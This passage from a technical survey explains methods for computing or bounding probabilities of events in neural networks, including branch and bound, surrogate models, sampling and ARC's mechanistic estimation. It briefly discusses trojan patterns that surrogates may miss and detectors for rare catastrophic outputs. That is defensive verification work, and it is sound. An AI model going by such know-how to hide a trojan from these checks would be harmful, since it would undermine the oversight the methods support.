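Later layers divide each polytope further. Even with a single input, the number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth, because a network with two neurons per layer can fold the interval from 0 to 1 repeatedly and double the number of pieces each time. The difficulty is then the number of pieces, since the length of each one is trivial to compute.

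*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) cites running times for SpaceScanner, a tool by Converse and colleagues that divides the input space into polytopes. Converse and colleagues tested it on a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for crewless aircraft. The network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Only two inputs varied, by up to 5% of their range, and SpaceScanner took an average of 33 minutes per question.

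### Weighted model integration

Volumes are enough only if the inputs are uniformly distributed. Weighted model integration is more general. It uses a logical formula to describe the allowed cases and a weight function to describe how likely they are. The formula can contain on/off variables and linear inequalities over real variables. The total weight is a sum over the on/off variables and an integral over the real ones, restricted to the cases that make the formula true.

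A ReLU with weighted sum z and output h becomes the condition "(z > 0 and h = z) or (z ≤ 0 and h = 0)". The weight function is the input distribution, which can be learned from data. If it is a polynomial on each of several polytopes, the integrals have exact solutions. A conditional probability is the ratio of two such integrals.

In the two-input example, suppose large values of x1 are more common in the data, and a density of 2 × x1 fits well. The polytopes stay the same, but each part of the square is now weighted in proportion to x1. The probability of "u on" is 2/3 and the probability of "u on and y > 0" is 41/96, so P(y > 0 given u on) rises from 1/2 to 41/64.

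Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani proposed this framework for verifying AI systems in 2024. Boetius and colleagues note that the three provided no code and reported no running times, so it is unclear how large a network the method can handle. The method still has to deal with the same polytopes, and a learned density with many pieces divides them further.

### Counting unsafe inputs

In 2023, Marzari and colleagues proved that a restricted version of the problem, called #DNN-Verification, is #P-complete. The task is to compute the fraction of a network's inputs that violate a safety property, which is the probability of a violation under a uniform distribution.

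In later experiments on three ACAS Xu networks, with all five inputs free to vary, their program ProVe_SLR found violation rates of 1.43%, 0.15% and 2.20%. It took between 4 hours 35 minutes and 12 hours 21 minutes per network. Boetius and colleagues describe these values as exact, but they are presumably exact only for inputs of limited precision, because the program cuts the input space into boxes and a finite number of boxes cannot perfectly match a slanted boundary.

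### Branch and bound with boxes

Boetius and colleagues also cut the input space into boxes, but their program gives guaranteed lower and upper bounds at every stage. It builds on branch and bound, a standard technique in ordinary network verification, and bounds P(y > 0) as follows.

1. Start with one box that contains every input, a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1.
2. Take the boxes with the highest probability. For each one, compute a range that is guaranteed to contain y for every input in the box.
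3. If y is positive throughout a box, add the box's probability to the lower bound. If y is negative throughout, subtract it from the upper bound. Discard the box in both cases.
4. Cut each remaining box in two along one input, and return to step 2.

The gap between the bounds is always the total probability of the undecided boxes.

The simplest way to get a range for y is to pass intervals through the network. In the two-input example, one box has x1 between 3/4 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 1/4. In this box, x1 − x2 is between 1/2 and 1, and x1 + x2 − 1 is between −1/4 and 1/4. So u is between 1/2 and 1, v is between 0 and 1/4, and y is between 0 and 3/4. It reaches 0 only at a corner, which has probability zero, so the whole box counts towards the lower bound.

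For the box just above it, with x2 between 1/4 and 1/2, the same calculation gives a range for y from −1/4 to 3/4, which doesn't show whether y can be negative. In this box, y is never negative. The range is too wide because the intervals for u and v ignore that both neurons depend on x2, which cancels when they are added. Boetius and colleagues therefore use CROWN, an existing method that bounds each neuron by linear functions of the inputs and can account for such cancellations.

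With plain intervals, cutting the square into smaller and smaller boxes gives the following bounds. The true value is 5/16, or 0.3125.

| Side of each box | Undecided boxes | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 of 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1/4 | 6 of 16 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 1/8 | 12 of 64 | 0.219 | 0.406 |
| 1/16 | 24 of 256 | 0.266 | 0.359 |

From the second row on, halving the side halves the gap and doubles the number of undecided boxes. The gap never closes because part of the boundary of "y > 0" is diagonal. Boetius and colleagues prove that the bounds converge to the true value if the boundary has probability zero, so with continuous inputs the method is generally exact only in the limit. A yes-or-no question, such as whether a probability is at least 0.95, can be answered in finitely many steps unless the probability is exactly 0.95. If every input has finitely many values,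 the boxes eventually shrink to single inputs and the result is exact. Boetius and colleagues don't account for rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic.

With n inputs, halving the side multiplies the number of undecided boxes by about 2^(n−1) if the boundary runs across all the inputs. Reducing the gap by a factor of about 1,000 takes ten halvings, which multiply the number of undecided boxes by 1,024 with two inputs and by about a trillion with five.

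The table below shows their bounds for the three ACAS Xu networks, computed on a desktop computer without a graphics processor.

| Network | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | ProVe_SLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% |
| N4,9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.00% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% |
| N5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% |

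With five inputs, 60 times as much work should shrink the gap by a factor of 60^(1/4), or about 2.8, according to the estimate above. Between one minute and one hour, the gap shrank by a factor of 2.6 for the first and third networks and about 7 for the second. At the predicted rate, halving the remaining gap would take about 16 hours. The box method took an average of 21 seconds on the questions for which SpaceScanner needed 33 minutes, where only two inputs varied.

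The method needs an input distribution for which the probability of a box is easy to compute. Independent inputs, mixtures and Bayesian networks qualify. For correlated Gaussian inputs, an extra linear layer at the start of the network can produce them from independent Gaussian inputs.

### Branch and bound with neurons

An image has hundreds or thousands of inputs, too many to split one at a time. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on the neurons instead. Each step picks a neuron that could be on or off and creates a branch for each case. Within a branch, linear functions bound the output and the other neurons, and the probabilities that the resulting inequalities hold give lower and upper bounds for the branch. Once every neuron in a branch has a fixed state, the network is linear there and the two bounds are equal.

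The method therefore finishes in a finite number of steps. In the two-input example, splitting on u and then on v produces the four triangles and the exact answer, 5/16. The method is the polytope method with one improvement: it stops splitting a branch when further splits could not change the answer.

However, each branch needs the probability of a polytope, which is much harder to compute than that of a box. Wang and Tsiotras say that computing it analytically can take too long with many inputs, so in their experiments they estimate it from random samples. Their answers are therefore not exact, but they hold with statistical confidence above 99.99% on nearly all problems.

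The experiments test whether a network keeps its answer with probability at least 0.95 when small Gaussian noise is added to an input. The table shows the share of these questions that each method answered within 120 seconds. For neuron splitting, it shows the result for the better of two versions.

| Network | Inputs | Splitting boxes | Splitting neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92% | 48% |
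| Text classifiers (safenlp) | 30 | 42% | 99.8% |
| MNIST, 6 hidden layers of 256 | 784 | 23% | 100% |
| MNIST, 10 hidden layers of 1,024 | 784 | 7% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 4 convolutional layers | 3,072 | 0% | 33% |

Splitting boxes works better with five inputs, and splitting neurons with 30 or more. The results for the large networks in the table are less impressive than their size suggests, because the questions are easier than those for ACAS Xu. The noise is small, so many neurons never change state, and the program can stop as soon as a bound crosses 0.95, without finding the probability itself.

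### Conditional probabilities from two sets of bounds

We bound P(B given A) by bounding P(A and B) and P(A) separately. Dividing the lower bound on P(A and B) by the upper bound on P(A) gives the lowest possible ratio, and dividing the upper bound on P(A and B) by the lower bound on P(A) gives the highest. A can be a condition on a hidden neuron, because passing intervals through the network gives a range for every neuron.

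In the two-input example, with boxes of side 1/16, P(u on) is between 120/256 and 136/256, and P(u on and y > 0) is between 52/256 and 76/256. P(y > 0 given u on) is therefore between 52/136 (0.38) and 76/120 (0.63). This interval is 0.25 wide, compared with 0.09 for P(y > 0) from the same boxes.

A rare condition makes the interval much wider. In the next table, the true conditional probability is always 1/2, and both probabilities are known to within 0.01.

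| P(A) | Bounds on P(A) | Bounds on P(A and B) | Resulting bounds on P(B given A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.24 to 0.26 | 0.47 to 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 to 0.11 | 0.04 to 0.06 | 0.36 to 0.67 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0 to 0.02 | 0 to 1 |

If both probabilities are known to within δ, the interval for the conditional probability is about 2δ(1 + q)/P(A) wide, where q is the true value. To keep the interval the same width as P(A) gets smaller, δ has to shrink in proportion to P(A).

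Let A be the event that network N4,9 violates the safety property. After an hour, the bounds on P(A) were 0.08% and 0.29%. Even if we knew that P(A and B) was exactly 0.075%, P(B given A) could be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.94. Bounding a = P(A and B) and c = P(A and not B) instead, and combining them as a/(a + c), gives a somewhat narrower interval, but it does not help when both lower bounds are still zero.

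This problem does not arise if A is a simple condition on the inputs, such as "x1 is above 0.99". That condition is a box, so P(A) is known exactly and the search can start inside it. The conditional probability is an ordinary probability under a rescaled input distribution.

Boetius and colleagues use conditional probabilities of this kind to check fairness. For a network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, they test whether the ratio of P(yes given disadvantaged) to P(yes given advantaged) is at least a chosen level, commonly 0.8. The input distribution is a Bayesian network fitted to US census data. On networks with one hidden layer of ten neurons, their program finished within 30 minutes for up to seven inputs but exceeded its one-hour limit for eight.

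All eight inputs are discrete, with 2.4 billion possible combinations. Running such a small network on one combination takes roughly 100 additions and multiplications. At a billion operations per second, trying every combination would take about four minutes and give the exact ratio.

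## Can the check be run on a smaller model of the network?

We can also compute the probability on a surrogate, a smaller probabilistic model that stands in for the network. We summarise the network's internal variables as a few concepts, fit a Bayesian network or circuit of low treewidth over them, and run variable elimination on the result. The answer is exact for the surrogate but may differ from the network's value.

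### From neurons to a few features

Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues (2021) build a surrogate for an image classifier in *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation*.

1. Run the network on every image in a dataset and record each layer's values before the activation function.
2. Reduce each layer to a few features, for example with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of neurons that vary most across the data.
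3. Cut each feature's range into intervals, so that it takes only a few values.
4. Make one variable per feature, with all the features of the previous layer as its parents, and fill in its table by counting images.

One example is an MNIST classifier with about 98% validation accuracy, whose first layer alone has 5,408 values. Its surrogate has six on/off variables, two for each of three layers, and a treewidth of 3, so elimination needs tables of at most 16 entries.

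More detailed surrogates quickly require very large tables. Berthier and colleagues point out that a feature's table grows exponentially with the number of features in the previous layer. With ten features per layer and five intervals each, the table has a row for each of the 5^10 (about 9.8 million) combinations. MNIST has only 70,000 images, so nearly all the rows would have no data.

The surrogate also leaves out some dependencies. A whole layer of neurons determines the next layer, but two features of that layer do not, and the information they omit can make later features depend on each other in ways the graph does not show. The surrogate also treats the first layer's features as independent, because they have no parents in the graph.

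Berthier and colleagues prove that every image in the dataset has a probability above zero under the surrogate. Their proof does not limit the error in a conditional probability.

### How large the error can be

Let P be the network's distribution over the surrogate's concepts and Q the surrogate's own. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between P(S) and Q(S) for any event S. Suppose it is at most e, and write q for Q(B given A). Then

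P(B given A) − q = [P(A and B) − Q(A and B)] / P(A) + q × [Q(A) − P(A)] / P(A).

Each term is at most e/P(A) in size, so the two conditional probabilities differ by at most 2e/P(A). For e = 0.01 and P(A) = 0.05, the bound is 0.4. If the surrogate's conditional probability is 0.5, the network's could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9.

We can halve this bound. Let a be the difference P − Q for the event "A and B", and c the difference for "A and not B". The right-hand side equals [(1 − q) × a − q × c] / P(A), and neither a nor c exceeds e in size, so the error is at most e/P(A), or 0.2 in the example. No smaller bound holds in general. If the network gives "A and B" probability 0.03 and "A and not B" 0.02, and the surrogate swaps these two values, then e can be as small as 0.01, but the conditional probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, a difference of 0.2. Swapping the roles of P and Q gives the bound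 e/Q(A), which is convenient because we can compute Q(A) from the surrogate.

| P(A) | 2e/P(A) for e = 0.01 | e/P(A) for e = 0.01 | e needed for an error of at most 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.025 |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0025 |
| 0.01 | no limit | no limit | 0.0005 |
| 0.001 | no limit | no limit | 0.00005 |

A surrogate can be wrong about everything that happens inside an event with probability 1% and still be within 0.01 of the network in total variation. The conditions people most want to check are often this rare, such as a trojan pattern in an image or an unusual internal state. Fitting the surrogate to data adds to the problem because the usual measure of fit sums one term per data point, and a condition that holds for one image in 1,000 affects only one term in 1,000.

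### Learning a Bayesian network with a cap on treewidth

We can let an algorithm choose the connections between features, subject to a cap on treewidth, instead of connecting every feature to the whole previous layer. The cap limits how much computation a check needs. With 1,000 concepts of three values each and a cap of 5, elimination takes about 1,000 × 3^6 = 729,000 operations.

Nie, Mauá and colleagues (2014), in *Advances in Learning Bayesian Networks of Bounded Treewidth*, describe two ways to do this. The first writes the choice of connections and the treewidth limit as one integer programme and solves it exactly. The second draws random k-trees, which are graphs of treewidth k where adding any line would raise the treewidth, and looks for the best Bayesian network whose moral graph fits inside each one. They tested the methods on datasets with up to 100 variables. *Learning Bounded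 Treewidth Bayesian Networks with Thousands of Variables* (2016) presents a greedy method that scales to networks of that size. Its results suggest that finding good k-trees matters more than finding the best network inside each.

A limited literature search found no figure for how much the cap reduces fit on a trained network's concepts. The running example shows the trade-off on a small scale. Since y is on exactly when all three hidden neurons are on, a surrogate over h1, h2 and h3 is enough to determine y.

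| Lines in the surrogate | Treewidth | Total variation distance | P(y on given h1 on) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| h1–h2 and h2–h3 | 1 | 1/8 | 21/32 |
| All three pairs | 2 | 0 | 5/8 |

With treewidth 1, the surrogate is off by only 1/32 on this question. But suppose A is "h1 on and h3 off", which holds for one input in 16. In the network, h2 is always on when A holds, while the same surrogate puts the probability that h2 is on given A at 1/2.

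A capped surrogate can also miss a dependency completely. Suppose concepts c1 and c2 are independent and each is on with probability 1/2, while c3 is on when exactly one of them is on and off otherwise. Any two of the three are independent, so the best surrogate of treewidth 1 treats all three as independent. Its total variation distance from the true distribution is 1/2. When c1 and c2 are both on, c3 is always off, but the surrogate gives it a probability of 1/2 of being on. With a cap of k, a similar rule over k + 2 concepts causes the same failure.

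### Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits

Designers can also build the small model into the system from the start. In a concept bottleneck model, a neural network predicts a few concepts chosen by people, and a second part predicts the label from those concepts alone. An expert can correct a wrongly predicted concept before the second part runs. Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, replace the second part with a circuit that supports exact inference.

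The method starts from a causal graph over the concepts and the label. It runs variable elimination on the graph with symbols in place of numbers, and turns every multiplication and addition into a gate. Min-fill chooses the elimination order. Like other compiled circuits, the resulting circuit can be exponentially large, but once it is built, each query takes time proportional to the circuit's size. The circuit can also compute the effect of forcing a concept to a value.

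One of their datasets, MNISTAdd, shows why this is useful. Each example has two handwritten digits, and the label is their sum. The second digit is one more than the first in 80% of cases, with 9 followed by 0. If an expert corrects the first digit to 3, an ordinary concept bottleneck model does not change its prediction for the second digit. The circuit gives the second digit an 80% chance of being 4, but it does not take the image as input.

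Chen and Zhao combine the two sources by raising the neural network's probability to the power 1 − α and the circuit's to the power α, multiplying them, and rescaling so that the results add up to 1. Suppose the neural network gives 9 a probability of 0.9 and 4 a probability of 0.05, while the circuit gives 9 about 0.02 and 4 a probability of 0.8. After combining, 9 is about 2.6 times as probable as 4 when α = 0.3, but 4 is about 19 times as probable as 9 when α = 0.9.

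The other datasets are a version of MNISTAdd with coloured digits, the CelebA collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs, and samples from two published Bayesian networks, one for medical diagnosis and one for signalling in cells. All the models compared performed similarly on ordinary test data. Rotating the images by 180 degrees reduced the accuracy of the predicted concepts from above 92% to under 20% on MNISTAdd, and from more than 85% to about half on CelebA. After one correction on MNISTAdd, the new model predicted the label more accurately than the next best model by 23%. After two corrections on CelebA, the margin was 24%.

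The graphs are tiny, with three variables for MNISTAdd and six for CelebA. There are only 100 pairs of digits and 32 combinations of the five CelebA concepts, so listing them all would also give exact answers. The experiments are evidence that passing corrections through a causal graph helps, but they don't show that the method can handle large graphs.

Chen and Zhao's guarantee covers the neural network only indirectly. They measure error with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are equal. Without corrections, the expected error in the label is at most the neural network's error on the concepts plus the circuit's error on the label given the concepts. The theorem doesn't limit the neural network's error, and the rotated images show how large it can become. With corrections, the bound also includes the gap between the true concept probabilities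 for an image and the circuit's concept probabilities, which don't depend on the image. This gap generally remains even if the circuit is perfect.

By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so guaranteeing e = 0.01 this way requires a divergence of at most 0.0002.

These errors are also measured against data about the world, not the neural network's internal variables. Chen and Zhao fit the circuit to labelled data, so an exact check of P(smiling given high cheekbones) describes the labels in CelebA rather than what any neuron does when the network processes an image of a smile.

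### Can we measure the distance?

The error bound is useful only if we know e. The total variation distance is half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over every combination x of concept values. Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that computing it exactly is #P-complete even if the variables in each model are all independent. For two arbitrary Bayesian networks, even deciding whether the distance is zero is NP-hard. *Computational Explorations of Total Variation Distance* (2024) cites this result as an obstacle to its own methods.

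Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) give a randomised algorithm that estimates, to within any chosen percentage, the distance between two Bayesian networks with the same graph. It runs in polynomial time if the treewidth grows at most logarithmically with the number of variables.

The distance is the sum, over all combinations, of the amount by which P(x) exceeds Q(x). The algorithm replaces each amount with an overestimate that is easier to handle. It takes the smaller of the two models' table entries for each variable, multiplies these entries and subtracts the product from P(x). It then samples combinations in proportion to the overestimate and averages the ratio of the true amount to the overestimate. For n variables this average is at least 1/(2n), so a polynomial number of samples is enough.

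The sampling uses exact inference on a third network with the same graph, in which each variable holds a pair of values. This squares the number of entries in each table. With on/off variables and a treewidth of 20, the largest product table grows from 2^21 entries to 2^42.

*Total Variation Distance Estimation through Domain Reduction* (Bhattacharyya, Cormode and colleagues, 2026) extends the approximation of total variation distance to pairs of probabilistic circuits with different wiring. Both circuits must be smooth and decomposable, and must split the variables according to the same binary tree. We could use such methods to compare two surrogates, for example one fitted to training data and one fitted to data collected during use.

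In other cases, approximation is hard too. *Algorithms and Hardness for Estimating Statistical Similarity* (2025) proves that estimating one minus the distance to within a percentage is NP-hard for arbitrary Bayesian networks. According to *Approximating the total variation distance between spin systems* (2025), even estimating the distance with a small additive error is NP-hard for some models from physics.

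The problem is harder when one of the two models is a neural network. An additive estimate is easy if we can sample from both models and compute the probability of any given combination of concepts. We can do both for the surrogate. We can sample from the network by running it on random inputs, but the probability of a combination is a sum over all the inputs that produce it, and computing that sum is itself an exact check, which we wanted to avoid.

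In this setting, the network is a circuit that turns random inputs into samples. Sahai and Vadhan proved in 2003 that deciding whether the output distributions of two such circuits are close or far apart is complete for SZK (statistical zero knowledge), a class that researchers believe contains problems with no efficient algorithm. Like the earlier hardness theorems, this is a worst-case result.

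Lower bounds on e are easier to get than upper bounds. If an event has probability 0.31 in the network and 0.19 in the surrogate, e is at least 0.12. Showing that e is small requires ruling out a large difference for every event.

### Testing an extracted circuit against the full network

Interpretability researchers often extract a part of the network instead of fitting a new model. They can get an upper bound on e by running the extracted part and the full network on the same inputs, because the total variation distance is never more than the probability that the two disagree. If they disagree about the concepts being checked on at most 1% of inputs, e is at most 0.01. Researchers usually have to estimate the disagreement rate from a sample, so the bound holds only with statistical confidence.

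Many tests measure something weaker than agreement between a circuit and the full model on each input. Gao and colleagues, for example, tested whether a circuit could still perform its task. A circuit and the full model can each be right on 95% of inputs and still disagree on 10% of them, if they make their mistakes on different inputs.

A smaller model can agree closely with the network and still leave out the behaviour we want to check. In the running example, suppose we extract the circuit "y is on when h1 and h2 are on" and drop h3. The circuit agrees with the network on 15 of the 16 inputs, so e is 1/16. It gives P(y on given h1 on) = 6/8 instead of 5/8, an error of exactly e/P(A). It also gives P(y on given h1 on and h3 off) = 1 instead of 0.

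### The case for and against surrogates

A person can read a surrogate with a few named concepts and compare it with what they know about the subject. It is fast, and once fitted or compiled, it can answer many questions. Berthier and colleagues also propose using it while the network is in operation. They refit the tables to new data and look for changes, which would suggest that the inputs no longer resemble the training data. They also flag any input to which the surrogate gives probability zero.

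The main objection is that the surrogate may leave out the part of the network that produces the behaviour being checked. A trojan pattern of a few pixels may barely affect the features that vary most across ordinary images. If no image in the dataset contains the pattern, the tables also don't record how the network responds to it. Flagging inputs of probability zero helps only if the pattern moves a feature into an interval, or several features into a combination of intervals, that never occurs in the data.

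We can add the events of interest to the surrogate as concepts of their own. But if A is the only parent of B and we fill in the tables by counting, the surrogate's P(B given A) is the frequency in the data, which we could have counted without a surrogate. The surrogate helps only with combinations that are rare or absent in the data, and its estimates for those depend on the independence assumptions in its graph.

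Another reply is to use a concept bottleneck model, a network designed so that the label depends on the input only through predicted concepts. This requires people to choose concepts that are sufficient for the task and to label data with them, and it does not help with a network already trained in the ordinary way. The part that predicts the concepts is also still an unexamined neural network.

We can also use the surrogate to decide what to test, then run the tests on the real network. Berthier and colleagues look for feature intervals that the test images rarely reach, then use linear programming to construct an image that should reach one of them. They run every such image through the real network, and in early experiments the image often missed its target interval. They keep some of these near misses as starting points for further attempts.

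## What can be estimated when the exact value is out of reach?

### Sampling

We can estimate a conditional probability P(B | A) for any network by running it on random inputs. We draw inputs from the input distribution, keep those for which A holds, and compute the fraction for which B also holds. If A is "neuron h is on", a forward pass shows whether to keep an input.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, tells us how many samples are enough. The estimate is within ε of P(B given A) with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of inputs that satisfy A is at least

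ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.01 with 95% confidence, this is ln(40)/0.0002, or about 18,400. Reducing the error to 0.001 takes 100 times as many.

The formula does not depend on the induced width, the number of inputs or the number of neurons, so the size of the network affects only the time for each forward pass. Variable elimination is far from feasible on the 784-100-10 digit classifier, but the network has only 79,400 weights. At a billion weight operations per second, 18,400 passes take about 1.5 seconds.

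Rare conditions require many more draws. If A holds for one input in a million, we need about 1.8 × 10^10 draws to find 18,400 that satisfy it, which would take the same classifier 17 days. When A is a simple condition on the inputs, such as "these four pixels are white", we can usually restrict the draws to inputs that satisfy it, so its rarity doesn't matter. We usually can't do this when A is about a hidden neuron. We also can't draw more inputs if they come only from a fixed dataset. A one-in-a-million condition will probably hold for none of the 70,000 images in MNIST.

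Sampling cannot show that something never happens. If B is absent from all 18,400 samples that satisfy A, we can say with 95% confidence only that P(B given A) is below about 3/18,400, or 0.00016. An estimate with an error of 0.01 is also of little use when the probability is much smaller than 0.01. To estimate a small probability p with a standard error of 10% of its value, we need about 100/p samples, which is 100 million for a one-in-a-million event.

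### Mini-bucket elimination

Mini-bucket elimination, which Dechter and Rish developed in the 1990s, gives guaranteed bounds. It is variable elimination with a limit i on the number of variables in any product table. When the factors in a bucket together cover more than i variables, the algorithm splits them into groups, called mini-buckets, that each cover at most i variables, and processes each group separately.

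This changes the result, because the sum of a product is not the product of separate sums. But if f and g are never negative, then

When the sum over X of f × g is too hard to compute exactly and f is nonnegative, replacing g with its minimum or maximum over X gives lower and upper bounds: (sum over X of f) × (min over X of g) ≤ sum over X of f × g ≤ (sum over X of f) × (max over X of g).

The algorithm therefore sums X out of one mini-bucket and takes the maximum over X in the others, which makes the final number an upper bound. Taking the minimum instead gives a lower bound.

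To estimate P(h1 on and h2 on) in the running example, we can eliminate x3 first. Its bucket holds P(x3), the table for h1 over x1, x2 and x3, and the table for h2 over x2, x3 and x4. Their product would cover four variables, so with a limit of three we put P(x3) and h1's table in one mini-bucket and h2's table in another. If we take the maximum of h2's table over x3, h2 counts as on whenever x2 or x4 is on, and if we take the minimum, it counts as on only when both are. Averaging over x1 and x4 gives the following values.

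| x2 | h1 | h2, using the minimum | h2, using the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

To bound the probability that h1 and h2 are both on, we multiply the entry for h1 in each row by a single entry for h2 and average the two rows. The smallest h2 entry gives a lower bound of 3/16, and the largest gives an upper bound of 7/16. The exact value is 6/16. P(h1 on) is exactly 1/2 and needs no split, so dividing the bounds by it puts P(h2 on given h1 on) between 3/8 and 7/8. The exact value is 6/8.

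The limit i sets the trade-off between memory use and how tight the bounds are. With on/off variables, raising it by one doubles the largest table the algorithm may have to store, and a limit of 31 keeps every stored table within 8 GB. Merging two mini-buckets never loosens the bounds, so a higher limit usually tightens them, although it can also lead to a different grouping that gives looser bounds. Once i exceeds the induced width, no bucket needs splitting and the answer is exact.

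Mini-bucket elimination works poorly on trained networks for two reasons. First, it splits buckets but not single factors, so a neuron with 784 inputs still needs a table over 785 variables unless we first rewrite it with running totals. Second, the zeros in a neuron's table weaken the bounds. For any setting of the inputs, one of the two entries for the neuron's output h is 0 and the other is 1, so the minimum over h is 0 and the maximum is 1. If the neuron's table is in a mini-bucket that takes the minimum, the lower bound for the whole calculation is zero. If it is in one that takes the maximum, the upper bound no longer depends on how the inputs determine h. The bounds remain correct, but they can be too wide to use.

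### Rare outputs of small transformers

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025), Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center compared ways to estimate probabilities too small for ordinary sampling. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and random input texts from explicitly defined distributions. They estimated the probability that the model's most likely next token was a particular rare one.

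Importance sampling draws samples from a different distribution under which the event is common, then weights each sample to correct for the change. Suppose a neuron is on only when all 20 of its fair inputs are on, which has probability 2^(−20), about one in a million. If we draw each input as on with probability 0.9, the neuron is on in about 12% of samples. Each of those samples gets a weight of (0.5/0.9)^20, about 7.8 × 10^(−6), and the rest count as zero, so the average is again about one in a million. A few hundred samples are enough for a reasonable estimate.

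The other family, activation extrapolation, runs the model on ordinary random inputs and fits a probability distribution to the scores it assigns to tokens. If a rare token's score trails the best score by 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, a fitted Gaussian puts the probability that the token comes first at about 3 in 10 million, even though it never came first in the samples. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the true tail matches the fitted shape.

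Importance sampling did best in the experiments, followed by activation extrapolation and then ordinary sampling. The models tested were tiny by current standards, so the ranking may not hold for larger ones. Importance sampling also depends on a search for inputs that lead to the event, and that search could easily miss a behaviour that only one unusual pattern triggers.

### The matching sampling principle

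The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since concentrated on estimates that come from analysing a network's structure. *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the potential gain with a detector that flags an output as catastrophic only if three predicates are all true. Each predicate is true for one input in a million, and the three are independent, so the detector flags one input in 10^18. Plain sampling would need about 10^18 runs to find one, while estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them takes about 3 × 10^6 runs.

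The second figure is only a rough minimum, because a million runs contain one occurrence of each predicate on average. With 100 million runs per predicate, the product would have a standard error of about 17%, and the total number of runs would still be far below 10^18. The assumption of independence matters far more. A slight dependence could raise the true probability to 10^(−12), a million times the estimate, and no practical number of samples would reveal the dependence. The independence therefore has to follow from the structure of the network and the input distribution.

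ARC's matching sampling principle is a conjecture that an analysis of this kind can always do at least as well as sampling. It concerns a network with parameters θ that takes two inputs, a context c and a random input x, and the goal is to estimate the average output over x. According to the principle, every architecture has an estimator, and every θ has a piece of advice at most proportional to θ in length, such that for every tolerance ε:

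- The estimator's running time is at most proportional to that of 1/ε² forward passes.
- Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the average variance of the output, which is what 1/ε² samples would achieve.
- It is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces the answer from the network's structure.

The context is there to prevent a trivial solution. If there were only one average to estimate, the advice could simply contain the answer.

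"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but the Alignment Research Center gives an example. Suppose there is reason to expect a network's average output to be 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of the 100 inputs tested, out of 2^n possible inputs. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator should answer 100/2^n, because it has found no structural reason for the other inputs to behave like those 100.

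The argument for the principle is that a large enough deviation must have a cause. For example, a simple analysis might predict an average output of 0.5 for a circuit with 100 input bits when the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If the difference is too large to be chance, something in the circuit explains it. Several gates might share inputs, and the advice can include this fact. Or only ten of the bits might affect the output, and the advice can list them so that the estimator can try all 1,024 of their settings.

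This is an intuition, not a proof, because an explanation might be too long to use as advice, or short but very hard to find. To address the difficulty of finding one, ARC proposes a version of the conjecture in which another algorithm monitors training and builds the advice as training proceeds, taking time at most proportional to the training time.

The principle does not contradict the earlier hardness results for approximation, because it requires only the accuracy that sampling already achieves in the same time. With N samples, the squared error is proportional to 1/N, so its sum over all N grows without limit, like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + .... ARC also made the stronger conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can always keep the corresponding sum finite, which amounts to a logarithmic speed-up over sampling. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues,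 2026) reports estimators that achieve this on several problems, including estimating the fraction of settings that satisfy a random logical formula. It also reports a counterexample to the stronger conjecture, found by an internal OpenAI model and checked in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Hilton and colleagues consider the counterexample only a small piece of evidence against the matching sampling principle, which remains open.

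### Passing cumulants from layer to layer

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied the simplest case, a fully connected network before training. Its weights are independent random numbers, its inputs are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and every layer has the same number of neurons, n. Their algorithm takes the weights of one network and estimates its average output over random inputs. If the output is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, that average is the event's probability.

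The method describes each layer's activations by their cumulants, numbers that summarise the shape of a distribution. First-order cumulants are means. Second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian, for which they are all zero. For three variables, the average of the product is

E[XYZ] = E[X]E[Y]E[Z] + E[X]Cov(Y, Z) + E[Y]Cov(X, Z) + E[Z]Cov(X, Y) + κ(X, Y, Z),

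where κ(X, Y, Z) is their joint third-order cumulant.

In the running example, y is on when h1, h2 and h3 are all on, so P(y on) is the average of their product. The means are 1/2, 1/2 and 3/4. The covariance is 1/8 between h1 and h2 and 1/16 for each other pair, and the third-order cumulant is −1/32.

| Cumulants included | Estimate of P(y on) |
|---|---|
| Means only | 6/32 |
| Means and covariances | 11/32 |
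| Up to third order | 10/32 (exact) |

Using only the means is equivalent to treating the neurons as independent. Adding the covariances removes most of the resulting error, and adding the third-order term removes the rest.

In a real network, we cannot find these numbers from a truth table, so the algorithm works them out one layer at a time.

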